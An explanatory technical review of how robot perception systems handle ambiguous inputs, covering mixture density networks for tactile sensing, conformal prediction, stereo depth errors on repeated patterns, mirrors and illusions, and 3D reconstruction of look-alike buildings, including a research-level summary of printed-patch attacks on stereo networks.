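Adding ambiguous taps to the test made the position error of both standard methods more than five times as large. The last column shows that ambiguous training data did not spoil the models' estimates for clear taps. The neural network even estimated angles better after training on the larger set. But curvature errors on clear taps stayed several times higher when the training data had included ambiguous taps.

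Leaving out the ambiguous taps helps diagnose the problem but is a poor remedy, because the filter depends on the true position of each tap, which is what a working robot is trying to measure.

### Weights, means and widths

A mixture density network outputs a whole probability curve instead of one number. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) credits the design to Christopher Bishop, who described it in 1994. The curve is a sum of K bell-shaped Gaussian components:

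p(y | x) = Σₖ αₖ(x) · N( y; μₖ(x), σₖ(x)² )

Here x is the reading and y is the position. Each component has a mean μₖ (a candidate position), a width σₖ (the uncertainty around that candidate) and a weight αₖ (the candidate's share of the probability). The Bristol network had five components, so it produced 15 numbers for each tap. Its last layer used one function to make the weights positive and sum to 1, and another to keep the widths positive.

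Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the true positions yₙ over all training taps:

L = −Σₙ ln [ Σₖ αₖ(xₙ) / (σₖ(xₙ)√(2π)) · exp( −(yₙ − μₖ(xₙ))² / 2σₖ(xₙ)² ) ]

The loss is low when the curve is high at the true position. Because the components are added before the logarithm is taken, it is enough for one of them to be close to the true position. With a single component of fixed width, the formula reduces to squared error.

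### Two equally likely contacts

Suppose a reading fits a ridge 12 mm to the left (−12) or 12 mm to the right (+12) equally well, and the training labels scatter by 0.5 mm around each position. The network starts with two equally weighted components, centred at −2 and +2 mm and each 6 mm wide. At a training label of +12, the right-hand component's density is about four times the left-hand one's, so it accounts for 79% of the total.

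The loss moves each mean in proportion to its share. *Modeling Depth Ambiguity* (Bian, Xu and Gao, 2026) derives this for networks that estimate depth. In this example, a label of +12 pulls the right-hand component 2.7 times as strongly as the left-hand one. A label of −12 has the opposite effect, so over many taps the two means move apart. Once they are well separated, a label on one side no longer shifts the component on the other. Each tap needs only its one true label. However, the components must start slightly different, or they would receive identical pulls and never separate.

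After training, the mixture has components at −12 and +12 mm, each 0.5 mm wide with a weight of one half, and its average loss is 1.42 per tap. The best single Gaussian is centered at 0 with a width of 12 mm, and its average loss is 3.90. The mixture's density at the true position is typically 12 times the single Gaussian's.

If the robot needs one position, the program can report the highest peak. Lloyd and colleagues approximate this by choosing the component with the largest ratio of weight to width, so a narrow component can be chosen over a more probable broad one. For example, a component with weight 0.2 and width 0.5 mm ranks above one with weight 0.8 and width 4 mm. They note that other tasks might call for the component with the largest weight instead.

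### What five components achieved

The mixture network was the most accurate model on clear taps, except for a near tie on angle in the last column of the table. On the full test set, it had the lowest curvature error, but the ordinary network had lower error for position and angle. The paper's general claim of improved accuracy obscures this difference.

Much of this gap is expected, because picking one candidate instead of averaging raises the error by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, when two positions are equally likely. The measured ratio was 1.44 for position and 1.72 for angle, so something else must have contributed to the angle error.

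The mixture has the advantage of showing which taps have uncertain predictions. Lloyd and colleagues plotted the predictions against the true values and coloured them by entropy, a measure of how spread out the probability curve is. The uncertain predictions formed patterns that matched the known ambiguities. Those for the flat surface lay in a band around 0 mm whatever the true position, and taps that missed the sharp ridges clustered at both ends of the range. Angle predictions were uncertain for the flatter shapes, and curvature predictions were uncertain for the sharper ones.

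The team then tried discarding taps with high entropy. Rejecting about one tap in ten reduced the position error from 5.1 to about 0.7 mm and the angle error from 15.7° to about 1°. This was close to the accuracy on the filtered data, and the robot did not need to know the true positions. The rejected taps had contributed some 98% of the squared position error, with a typical error of around 16 mm. The team identified the useful range of thresholds from the test results, so a robot in a new setting would need fresh data to set its own.

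### Mixtures at the edges of objects

A similar ambiguity arises in camera images at the outline of an object, where one pixel can cover part of a chair and part of the wall behind it. A network that outputs one depth per pixel often places such a pixel in the empty space between them. Bian and colleagues replaced the last layer of Depth Anything 3, a network that estimates depth from ordinary images, to output four components per pixel. The table shows the average distance from the predicted points near object edges to the nearest true surface point, on single images from one set of indoor scenes.

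| Version | Error at edges |
|---|---|
| Original network, one depth per pixel | 57 mm |
| Original network with further training | 54 mm |
| Several output heads, trained with an ordinary loss | 50 mm |
| Mixture, best candidate selected | 25 mm |
| Mixture, candidates averaged | 114 mm |

Extra outputs alone helped little, so most of the gain came from the mixture loss and from selecting a candidate. The change reduced speed only slightly, from 37 frames a second to 33. Two components worked about as well as four, and eight were slightly worse.

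The measure favours mixtures because it counts only the distance from each point to the nearest true surface. If the network assigns a pixel of the chair to the wall, the point may still lie close to a real surface and score well. The result shows that the points no longer float in mid-air, but not how often they are on the correct surface. The Bristol test penalized wrong choices in full, which helps explain why selecting a peak looked worse there.

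### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

Training on another 9,000 taps would not help the fingertip's network distinguish −12 mm from +12 mm, because the new labels would be split in the same way. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. More taps would help with a shape missing from the training set, where the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from having too few examples. The division between the two kinds depends on the sensor, and a second touch can resolve an ambiguity that remains after one.

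A common way to separate the two is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. Suppose ten mixture networks process the same tap. If the input is ambiguous, all ten give left and right a probability of one half each. If the shape is unfamiliar, five may give left a probability near one, and the other five may do the same for right. The average is one half each in both cases, but the networks' answers differ only in the second. *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (Kulkarni and Reddy, 2026) uses this method for the direction of a radar echo. The width of each network's curve represents the uncertainty in the input, and the variation between networks represents the uncertainty in the model.

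The formula in the radar work can also lose the second answer, because it multiplies the curves for two possible vehicles, whereas a mixture adds them. If the formula is taken literally, multiplying two such curves over the same angle gives a single curve that peaks between the vehicles.

Comparing several networks does not reveal the ambiguity if each one can output only a single number. Ten networks trained on squared error would all output 0 mm in the example, and their agreement would look like certainty. A standard Gaussian process has a related weakness because its variance describes how well the data determine its average prediction, and the model assumes the same noise for every reading.

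An error bar, even a correct one, cannot show that there are two separate answers. On the flat surface, every position from −15 to +15 mm is equally likely, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 8.7 mm. Two sharp, equally likely candidates at −8.7 and +8.7 mm have the same mean and standard deviation. A robot could resolve the second case with one well-chosen tap, but on the flat surface another tap nearby would give it no new information. Entropy separates the two cases, and Lloyd and colleagues found that it distinguished ambiguous taps from ordinary ones much more clearly than the standard deviation did.

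### Sets with a stated coverage rate

A candidate that a network gives a 90% probability may be right less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction corrects for this by returning a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. It works with any model that scores candidates, but it needs labelled examples that weren't used in training.

*Conformal Predictions for Human Action Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a recipe for choosing which answers to include in a set. To apply it to the fingertip, an engineer would divide the positions into cells and collect 99 calibration taps. Each tap's score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true cell. For 90% coverage, the cutoff is the 90th score, counting up from the lowest. If that score is 0.65, the set for a new tap contains every cell with a probability of at least 0.35.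 A tap with 0.97 on one cell gets one answer, while a tap with 0.50 on the left cell and 0.48 on the right gets two.

The guarantee assumes that the new tap is drawn in the same way as the calibration taps. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor network, although the sets will be large. The simple recipe can also return an empty set on the flat surface, where the probability is spread over so many cells that none may reach 0.35.

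For continuous answers, *Highest Probability Density Conformal Regions* (2024) keeps only the values where the estimated density is high, so the prediction set can consist of separate intervals. In the worked example, two intervals, each 2 mm wide, would cover about 95% of cases, whereas a 95% error bar around zero would be 47 mm wide. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024) tested high-density sets on artificial data, using a four-component mixture density network. They were shorter than the sets from competing methods, and their coverage stayed close to the 90% target across different inputs.

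Coverage generally holds only on average. If one tap in ten is ambiguous, a method that always covers the truth on clear taps and never on ambiguous ones still reaches 90% coverage. A designer can calibrate separately for each kind of input, as *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) does for different types of image search. The designer must then be able to recognize the kind of input beforehand.

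The guarantee also applies only to the quantity that was calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) builds sets for individual points on an object and combines them into a set of possible poses. After calibration on real images, coverage of the points nearly matched the target, but coverage of the poses was 30–45% lower. Misses add up when every point has to be covered. If each of eight points is covered 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight are covered only 66% of the time.

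Finally, the new inputs have to resemble the calibration data. Calibration taps on hard plastic ridges give no guarantee for soft fruit or a worn rubber tip. Randomly placed taps also give no guarantee for a robot that chooses each touch based on the last one, unless the designer calibrates the whole sequence.

### Touching again

A robot with a set of candidate answers can sometimes choose an action that works for all of them. Otherwise, it can take another measurement. The image-search system acts when its set is small and asks the user a question when the set is large. A robot could similarly touch again when its set is large.

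Where the fingertip taps next determines whether it can tell the candidate positions apart. Suppose the ridge is 12 mm to the left or right of the fingertip. If the fingertip moves parallel to the ridge and taps again, it gets the same reading in either case. If it moves 12 mm to the right, the ridge is either directly under it or 24 mm away and out of reach, so one tap shows which candidate is correct.

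*BayesContact* (Kamireddypalli, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice for a robot putting a peg into a hole. The robot first looks with a depth camera and keeps many weighted candidates for the hole's position and angle. For each possible probe, a physics simulator predicts what the robot would feel under each leading candidate. The program calculates how much each result would reduce the entropy of the weights, averages the reductions, and picks the probe with the largest average.

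The table shows the average error in angle for a toothed rectangular hole in simulation.

| Method | Error in angle |
|---|---|
| Camera only, many candidates | 107° |
| Camera and touch, one Gaussian | 93° |
| Camera and touch, probing at the leading candidate | 35° |
| Camera and touch, most informative probe | 25° |

Touch helped little when the program could keep only one answer with one error bar. On a real robot, probing raised successful insertions from 3 to 6 out of 10 attempts for this hole, and from 3 to 5 out of 10 for a plain rectangular one. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be chance. The robot also aims at the weighted average of its remaining candidates, so any weight left on a wrong angle shifts its aim away from the right one.

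A program that keeps a limited number of candidate poses may drop the true one after a misleading touch, and later touches cannot bring it back. To address this, Marić, Caroleo and colleagues train a network to propose new poses that fit each reading, and add these to the existing candidates at every contact (*Diffusion-based Inverse Model of a Distributed Tactile Sensor for Object Pose Estimation*, 2026). Their robot starts with no camera and no good initial guess, so ambiguity can persist over several touches.

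If the fingertip stays in contact with the object, one answer per reading may be enough. *Pose and shear-based tactile servoing* (2023) describes a later Bristol system that outputs a single Gaussian for each reading and combines successive readings with a filter. When the Gaussian is wide, the filter gives more weight to the earlier estimate. This suits a robot that already has a rough estimate of its position, but not one touching the object for the first time.

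Each extra touch takes time and can move the object. *Bayesian Active Object Recognition and 6D Pose Estimation from Multimodal Contact Sensing* (2026) points out that the robot must also plan a safe path to an object whose position is still uncertain. Some ambiguities remain however many nearby touches the robot makes. On a uniform flat surface, for example, the fingertip has to move until it finds an edge.

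## Stereo depth networks misled by repeated patterns and flat pictures

Many robots use two cameras mounted side by side to locate an object before touching it. A nearby object appears further to the left in the right camera's picture than in the left camera's, while a distant one appears in almost the same place in both. A stereo program finds the same point in both pictures, measures this sideways shift (the disparity) in pixels, and converts it to a distance. If another part of the picture looks like that point, the program can match the wrong pair and report a distance that is too short or too long.

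### From a shift in pixels to a distance

da Silva, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision*, give the conversion as

Z = fB / d

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras (the baseline) and d the shift. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 12 cm apart, fB is 84 pixel-metres, and a shift of 20 pixels means a distance of 4.2 m.

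Now suppose the cameras face a railing whose bars repeat every 5 pixels. To match a point on a bar, the program compares the area around it with areas in the other picture at various shifts, and gives each shift a cost that measures how different the two areas look. The lowest cost wins. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write the resulting ambiguity as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the cost for pixel x, s is the repeat in pixels and n is any whole number. The true shift of 20 pixels therefore has rivals every 5 pixels.

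| Shift | Distance |
|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 8.4 m |
| 15 pixels | 5.6 m |
| 20 pixels (true) | 4.2 m |
| 25 pixels | 3.4 m |
| 30 pixels | 2.8 m |

The aliases are evenly spaced in pixels but not in metres. If the robot moves to 2.1 m from the railing, the shift and the repeat both double, and the nearest aliases move to 1.7 m and 2.8 m. They stay at four fifths and four thirds of the true distance because the baseline is four times the 3 cm gap between bars. A time-of-flight camera's aliases are instead a fixed number of metres from the true distance.

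A blank wall also defeats matching, but differently. da Silva and colleagues point out that every shift fits a blank area equally poorly, whereas a repeated pattern has several good matches. Only one of these lines up both ends of the object. If the railing is 200 pixels wide, a match that is off by one bar leaves a bar unmatched at one end. A program that compares areas 11 pixels wide can detect this only near the ends. In the middle, it can use only dirt, wear and other small irregularities in the bars.

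### How networks choose a match

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists learned features among the modern answers to ambiguous matches. A learned feature is a set of numbers that describes a point and its surroundings, and it can include more context than raw pixels do. *MLG-Stereo* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how current networks use these features. The network computes them for both pictures and builds a table, called a cost volume, of how well each point matches its candidates at different shifts. In most recent designs, a recurrent unit then starts with an initial estimate of the shift and repeatedly corrects it, using the table entries around the current estimate.

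The starting point matters because each lookup covers only nearby shifts. Some networks start from a shift of zero, so on the railing the estimate would have to pass plausible matches at 5, 10 and 15 pixels before it reached 20. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2026) warn in *STEREOFLOW* that this kind of refinement can get stuck at a match that is only locally best. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by giving the recurrent unit a compressed summary of the whole table along with the local costs.

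Many networks also use models trained on single photographs. Depth Anything V2, for example, uses perspective, shading and familiar shapes to estimate which parts of a picture are nearer. Its output is relative, so a program must find a scale and an offset before comparing it with stereo shifts. This can be enough to resolve the ambiguity in the railing's depth. If the paving stones at its foot have an unambiguous match at 4.2 m, and the single-image model places the railing on those stones, then 5.6 m is implausible.

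Results collected by Wang and colleagues suggest that this knowledge helps in general. They compared networks trained only on computer-generated scenes and tested on real ones. On Middlebury, a set of detailed indoor scenes, RAFT-Stereo's estimated shift was off by more than 2 pixels at 9.3% of pixels, compared with 5.6% for DEFOM-Stereo, which uses a single-image depth model. On KITTI-2015, a set of street scenes, the rates at a 3-pixel threshold were 5.7% for RAFT-Stereo and 4.9% for DEFOM-Stereo. These figures cover all kinds of surface, so they don't show how much of the gain came from fewer errors on repeated patterns.

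### A picture of a corridor and a corridor

Depth cues from a single image can also be ambiguous. A photograph of a corridor, hung on a wall and viewed from the right spot, can produce the same image in one camera as a real corridor. A model given only that image has to rely on its training set, where such images nearly always came from real corridors. A second camera can resolve the ambiguity, because every printed point shifts between the two views by the same amount as the wall around it.

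*The 3D Mirage* (2025) collects 468 photographs of such illusions, including chalk drawings of holes in the pavement, murals and large advertisements, to test single-image models. About 80% are outdoors and 40% are on walkways, where a robot might have to decide whether to drive on. Annotators outlined each illusion and cut out any real people or objects inside it. The outlined area is known to be nearly flat, so it works much like a negative control, and any 3D structure a model finds there is false.

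Mirrors can mislead a stereo network even when its matching is correct. A reflected chair shifts between the two cameras exactly as a real chair behind the mirror would, so the network computes the distance to the reflection rather than to the glass. A single-image model may do better if the frame is visible and it recognizes the mirror, but this isn't reliable either. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) prepared training images with mirrors and found that single-image models might return the depth of either the surface or the scene reflected in it.

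### Eleven models on illusions

Yao and colleagues gathered almost 3,000 scenes with five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls or floors, printed or drawn pictures, videos playing on screens, holograms, and mirrors or other reflective and transparent surfaces. Most of the 178,912 training images came from web videos. To get the right depth for these, the team outlined each illusion by hand, fitted a plane to the real surface around it, and gave the illusion the depth of that plane. The test set had 617 stereo images of 72 real scenes, with distances measured by a laser-based depth camera. It covered only paintings, pictures and screens, so for the rest the team used Booster, an existing set of scenes with glass and shiny objects.

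The tests covered four single-image models, five stereo networks, and two models (DUSt3R and VGGT) that combine several views with strong prior assumptions about scenes. For a selection of these models, the table shows the share of pixels whose estimated shift was off by more than 2 pixels. "Aligned" means the researchers used the true distances to set the model's scale and offset, which a robot could not do.

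| Model | Flat pictures and screens | Transparent areas in Booster |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (one image) | 61.5% | 78.0% |
| DepthPro, aligned (one image) | 45.0% | 64.3% |
| VGGT (several images) | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| RAFT-Stereo (two images) | 24.3% | 67.8% |
| Selective-RAFT (two images) | 23.5% | 70.0% |
| Yao and colleagues' combined model | 26.7% | 56.8% |

On flat pictures, the stereo networks were clearly better, and their errors were mostly small. RAFT-Stereo's error exceeded 5 pixels at only 3.0% of pixels, compared with 30.6% for Depth Anything V2. The paper describes fine-tuning models on the illusion images before the test, which may have helped the stereo networks, so an off-the-shelf network could do worse.

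VGGT was wrong about as often as the single-image models, even though it can use more than one view and RAFT-Stereo's score shows that the two views contain most of the information needed. VGGT therefore seems to have failed to use information that was available. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards single-image cues, which suggests that better training could reduce the error.

On transparent surfaces every model did badly, and two cameras had little advantage over one.

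### Weighing two depth maps with a language model

If stereo fails on glass and single-image models fail on posters, a program that could identify the surface could use the more reliable of the two. Yao and colleagues base this choice on Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that takes both images and text. It receives the left camera's image, the stereo result, the single-image result, and a prompt about materials that typically break stereo matching, such as glass and mirrors. The program converts the model's internal features, rather than a written answer, into a map of how far to trust the stereo result at each pixel. It then uses the trusted areas to find the scale and offset of the single-image result, and a final network merges the two depth results.

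In Booster's transparent areas, this reduced the share of wrong pixels to 56.8%, about ten percentage points below the best stereo network's. Across all of Booster, the combined model got 13.8% of pixels wrong, compared with 16.8% for the best stereo network. On flat pictures, the combined model was slightly worse than plain RAFT-Stereo, perhaps because the prompts describe only the failures of stereo. The team found the illusions that fool single-image models too varied to describe in words.

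The claim that the combined model is best in all regions holds for the share of wrong pixels but not for the average error. In transparent areas, its average error was 7.3 pixels, compared with 7.2 for Depth Anything V2 and 6.0 for the aligned DepthPro.

The language model's contribution is also hard to isolate. A stereo-only version was wrong in 80.4% of transparent pixels, and merging in the single-image result lowered this to 69.9%. The full system lowered it to 56.8%, but it added both the language model and a new network that produces the trust map. Testing a version with that network but no language model would separate the two effects.

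### Printed patterns as a safety test

Repeated patterns occur by accident on fences and tiled walls, but someone could also add one deliberately. Xing and colleagues tested whether a printed patch could make a nearby surface look far away, which is the dangerous error for a car or robot because it may not brake. Earlier researchers had misled stereo networks by adding faint repeating noise to the entire picture. Nobody can do that to a real street, so Xing and colleagues confined the pattern to a poster-sized area.

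Simple repetition on a small patch had almost no effect. RAFT-Stereo estimated a depth of 7.1 m for a patch at 7 m, even though the cost formula predicts several equally good matches. Xing and colleagues conclude that repetition in a small area doesn't create enough ambiguity. The ends of the pattern probably help too, because on a small patch they are close to every point, and a modern network uses a wide area around each point. When the researchers left regular gaps between the repeats, the estimate rose to as much as 14.1 m. The cost formula doesn't explain this increase, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out the underlying theory.

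They then used a program to optimize the pattern and inserted it digitally into 40 pairs of street images, at a true distance of 5 m. They counted the attack as successful at a pixel if the estimated shift was far from the true value and close to zero, which makes the surface appear much farther away.

| Network | Earlier attacks, cut down to a patch | DepthVanish |
|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 2–6% | 55% |
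| DeepPruner | 5–8% | 97% |
| STTR | 3–5% | 92% |

Xing and colleagues consider a surface to have effectively disappeared once the rate passes 80%, so PSMNet resisted better than the other two. They also concede that the comparison with earlier attacks is unfair, because those attacks were not designed for patches. Patterns optimized against one network often, but not always, misled others.

In one physical test, the team used a phone to photograph a printed patch on a white board, moving the phone 30 cm sideways between the two shots. The networks generally placed the patch too far away, but by less than in simulation. The researchers attribute the smaller error to changes in lighting and the imprecise way they took the pictures. They also report that the patch disrupted the output of an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial stereo camera, from several angles and distances. The evidence for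 both tests is example images, so there is no physical success rate to compare with the simulated ones.

None of these systems had any protection. Xing and colleagues propose combining stereo with other sensors, training on adversarial patterns and watching for implausible jumps in depth, but did not test these measures. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested defences against a different kind of printed patch. Adversarial training, the most common defence, adds attacked images to the training data. It protected networks well against the patterns used in training but much less against new ones. The fringe projection network that failed on unfamiliar stripe counts had a similar problem, which suggests that the networks learned to recognize particular patterns rather than to resolve repetition in general.

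### Why an alias can pass the left-right check

A common way to find bad matches is to match twice, from left to right and from right to left, and compare the results. Knott, Luvizon and colleagues (2026), in *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection*, define the disagreement at a pixel x in the left image as

c = D_L(x) − D_R(x − D_L(x))

where D_L and D_R are the shifts found in the two directions. If the left map gives pixel 300 a shift of 20, its partner is pixel 280 in the right image. The right map should give that pixel a shift of 20 as well, which leads back to 300. If it gives 25 instead, the two disagree by 5 pixels and the program can discard the match. The check also flags points that only one camera can see, and it needs no true distances.

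But if the left map gives pixel 300 a shift of 25, its partner is pixel 275 in the right image, which lies on the next bar of the railing. The same shift of 25 fits the pattern just as well in the right map and leads back to pixel 300. The two maps agree exactly, so the railing passes the check with a depth of 3.4 m. If both maps make this mistake along the whole railing, the check fails only where the railing's end is matched to the background, in a strip about 5 pixels wide out of 200. This looks like the strip normally found beside any object, where one camera sees background that the other can't.

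How many aliases get through the check depends on how often matching in each direction lands on them. With one alias and independent errors in the two directions, the check catches nine out of ten wrong matches if each direction lands on the alias 10% of the time, but only one in ten if each does so 90% of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because the usual method runs the same network on a mirrored copy of the images, and any preference for the nearer of two candidates affects both runs.

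Knott and colleagues use the disagreement to improve the matching. At each round of refinement, their network receives the size and sign of each map's difference from the other, which it can use to correct that map. They compared this with the same extra training without these differences as input. The table shows the share of pixels where the two maps differed by more than 1 pixel, and the share where the shift was wrong by more than 2 pixels on Booster or 1 pixel on ETH3D, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes.

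| Network and test set | Maps disagree, without → with exchange | Wrong shift, without → with exchange |
|---|---|---|
| FoundationStereo, ETH3D | 4.99% → 3.26% | 0.68% → 0.61% |
| FoundationStereo, Booster | 7.86% → 3.60% | 9.27% → 9.24% |
| S²M²-L, ETH3D | 3.77% → 3.03% | 0.89% → 0.64% |
| S²M²-L, Booster | 11.60% → 7.90% | 11.17% → 11.86% |

Accuracy improved in nearly all of the study's comparisons, but greater agreement between maps did not always improve accuracy. For FoundationStereo on Booster, disagreement fell by more than half while the error rate hardly changed. For S²M²-L, the maps agreed more but were wrong more often. Knott and colleagues recognize that if training simply rewarded agreement, both maps could drift towards the same wrong answer, so they hold one map fixed while adjusting the other. That removes a bad incentive but adds no information that would distinguish a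 railing from its alias. Training for agreement may also make disagreement less useful for detecting errors, because fewer of the network's remaining errors produce it.

A third camera adds information if it is in the right place. If it is 15 cm from the left camera, the railing's true shift for that pair is 25 pixels, and the nearest aliases are at 5.3 m and 3.5 m instead of 5.6 m and 3.4 m. Of the five distances in the first table, only 4.2 m fits both pairs, much as a second frequency narrows the choice for a time-of-flight camera. At 24 cm, double the original baseline, the third camera would not help, because every alias of the first pair would also fit the second. Xing and colleagues list checks from several angles among their untested defences.

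### Keeping several matches open

Most stereo networks output one shift per pixel and are trained to bring it close to the true shift. Wang and colleagues argue that this pulls the output towards an average wherever several matches are plausible, so equal weight on shifts of 15 and 20 pixels would give 17.5 pixels and put the railing at 4.8 m. The robot fingertip's mixture network avoided the same problem.

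StereoFlow, the network that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a generative model instead. A conventional matching network first produces an estimate. The program adds random noise to it, and a second network, trained to correct noisy depth maps, refines the result in two steps. In principle, different noise can lead to different plausible maps, so the network doesn't have to average them. The next table separates the effects of the generative part and the new matching network. Scene Flow is the set of computer-generated scenes used for training, and the KITTI columns show the share of pixels off by more than 3 pixels.

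| Version | Scene Flow, average error | KITTI-2012 | KITTI-2015 | Time per image pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified DEFOM-Stereo | 0.43 pixels | 4.14% | 5.27% | 0.29 s |
| New matching network alone | 0.37 pixels | 3.80% | 4.55% | 0.28 s |
| With the generative part | 0.32 pixels | 3.55% | 3.92% | 0.39 s |

The generative part accounts for a little under half of the total improvement. Compared with other recent networks, StereoFlow was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, on three of four real test sets it had not trained on. On the fourth, ETH3D, it came second to BridgeDepth, with 1.7% wrong pixels against 1.3%. On reflective surfaces in KITTI-2012, its lead was negligible, at 5.62% against 5.66% for the next best network.

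Wang and colleagues name repeated patterns as a main source of ambiguity but don't score them separately, so the gains may come largely from sharper edges and finer detail. The design may also fail on a railing, because the generative part searches for alternatives around the first estimate. This is much faster, but if that estimate is a whole bar off, the true match may lie outside the region searched.

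StereoFlow's benchmark scores also don't measure whether repeated runs give more than one answer. *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* (2026) tests this with another generative network, HDiT-Stereo. It uses scenes of two overlapping, plain-coloured shapes, either of which could be in front, runs the network 50 times on each scene, and counts the scenes where both readings appear at least once. When one shape was slightly nearer, with a 4-pixel difference in shift, fewer scenes produced both readings, but some still did because plain surfaces offer little to match.

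A robot could use such runs to decide whether to look again from another position, but the runs may not include the true reading. Fifty runs will almost certainly include it if the network gives it a probability of 10%, but will miss it about a third of the time if the probability is 2%. The study advises against using HDiT-Stereo's uncertainty in safety-critical applications because it is an estimate from samples, not a calculated probability.

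## 3D reconstructions that merge look-alike places

A stereo program is given the relative placement of its two cameras, but a program that builds a 3D model from ordinary photographs has to estimate camera placement from the pictures. If two sides of a building look alike, the program can place a camera on the wrong side, along with everything in that camera's photograph.

### From photographs to a model

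*Orientation of ambiguous image sequences with similar and repeated structures* (Perda, Morelli and Remondino, 2025) reviews the steps of the traditional method, structure from motion. A program first finds distinctive points in each photograph, such as the corners of windows, and describes the area around each one with a list of numbers. It then compares pairs of photographs and matches the points whose descriptions are most alike.

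Many of these matches are wrong, so the program checks them against the geometry of the two cameras. A point in the first photograph could lie at any distance along the camera's line of sight. That line of sight appears in the second photograph as a line, called the epipolar line, and the matching point must lie on it. The program picks a few matches at random, calculates the camera positions they imply, and counts how many other matches fall close to their epipolar lines. After many tries, it keeps the positions that fit the most matches and discards the matches that don't fit.

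Each pair of photographs that passes becomes a link in a graph. The program uses the links to estimate each camera's position and direction (its pose), and locates each 3D point where the lines of sight from the cameras cross. Finally, it adjusts all the poses and points together to fit the photographs as closely as possible.

### How a building folds onto itself

Suppose a building is 12 m deep and its front and back look the same. One photographer stands 30 m in front of it and another stands 30 m behind it, so they are 72 m apart and facing each other. Their pictures are almost identical. Every window in one picture matches a window in the other, and all the matches are consistent with both pictures having been taken from nearly the same spot.

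The geometric check doesn't catch this mistake, because it rejects only matches that disagree with the rest. The program therefore puts both cameras in front of the building and merges the two façades into one. The second camera's position is wrong by half a turn around the building. For a tower with four similar sides, such as Big Ben, the error can be a quarter, a half or three quarters of a turn. Perda and colleagues show the same failure at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, where matches between the front and the back pass the check.

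A few false links can spoil a 3D model. With 200 photographs of a building's front and 200 of its back, there are 40,000 pairs that combine a front view with a back view. A filter that wrongly accepts one in a thousand of these pairs leaves 40 false links.

The two sides of a real building rarely look identical. *Doppelgangers* (Cai, Tung and colleagues, 2023) notes that the sides of Big Ben have different bricks and different backgrounds. Photographs usually contain enough information to tell the sides apart, but the matching program doesn't use it. *Doppelgangers++* (Xiangli, Cai and colleagues, 2024) explains that matching methods aim to find as many correspondences as possible and generally can't use negative evidence. For example, a statue that appears in only one picture wouldn't count against 200 matching windows.

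### Checking links around a loop

Many older remedies check whether the links between photographs contradict each other. Suppose photograph A shows the front of the building, B shows one end and C shows the back. Going from A to B is a quarter turn around the building, as is going from B to C, so going from C back to A should be a half turn that completes the circle. If the program has mistaken the back for the front, it reports no turn between C and A. The turns then add up to 180° instead of 360°, so at least one link must be wrong.

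But a loop can also consist of two photographs of the front, A and D, and one of the back, C. The program correctly reports no turn from A to D, but wrongly reports no turn from D to C or from C to A. The loop still closes, so the wrong links pass the check, much as an alias on a railing can pass the left-right check in stereo. The check catches them only if correct links also lead around the end of the building.

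Perda and colleagues tested 14 programs and settings on six ambiguous photo collections and judged the resulting 3D models by eye. The best got five of the six right. COLMAP, a widely used open-source program, failed on all six when it compared every photograph with every other. It got three right when it compared only photographs taken close together in sequence, because it then rarely compared front views with back views. Their own method groups photographs that share many matches and removes links between groups that aren't neighbours. It worked on four collections but failed on the other two, which were unordered photographs of landmarks.

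### A classifier for look-alike pairs

In 2023, Cai and colleagues framed the problem as classifying whether two photographs show the same surface or two similar ones. They collected landmark photographs from Wikimedia Commons, where descriptions often give the viewing direction. Two photographs that match well but show the north and south sides of a building form a look-alike pair. The training set has about 73,000 pairs, nearly half of them look-alikes.

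Cai and colleagues gave their network both photographs in a pair, along with maps of the distinctive points and of the points that another program had matched. These maps can supply the missing evidence that two photographs show different places. If both show the same façade, the matches should cover most of the area they share. If they show two look-alike façades, the matches may have a gap where only one façade has a statue. The reconstruction program drops every link between photographs that the network scores below a threshold, then continues as usual.

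This worked well on landmarks like those in the training set. In Perda and colleagues' comparison, it resolved four of the six collections, including both sets of landmark photographs on which their own method had failed. But it failed on a small set of cereal box pictures and gave an incomplete result for a street.

### Reusing a network that makes the same mistake

Doppelgangers++ replaces the 2023 network with one built on MASt3R, which predicts matches and a 3D point cloud from two photographs. MASt3R also merges look-alike places, but Xiangli and colleagues found that its internal activations contain enough information to tell such places apart. They therefore left MASt3R unchanged and trained two small classifiers on those activations.

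MASt3R treats its first and second image differently, so the program runs each pair in both orders and gets four scores between 0 and 1. If most scores are above one half, it keeps the highest, and if most are below, it keeps the lowest. For example, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.9, while 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.2. This pushes the results for true pairs and look-alikes further apart, so the exact threshold matters less.

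The team also added training pairs from everyday places. Their VisymScenes collection has 258,000 photographs from 149 sites, with GPS positions and compass directions. Two photographs that have many matching points but were taken from places far apart are probably look-alikes. The team used rules like this to create 47,000 training pairs and 3,180 test pairs.

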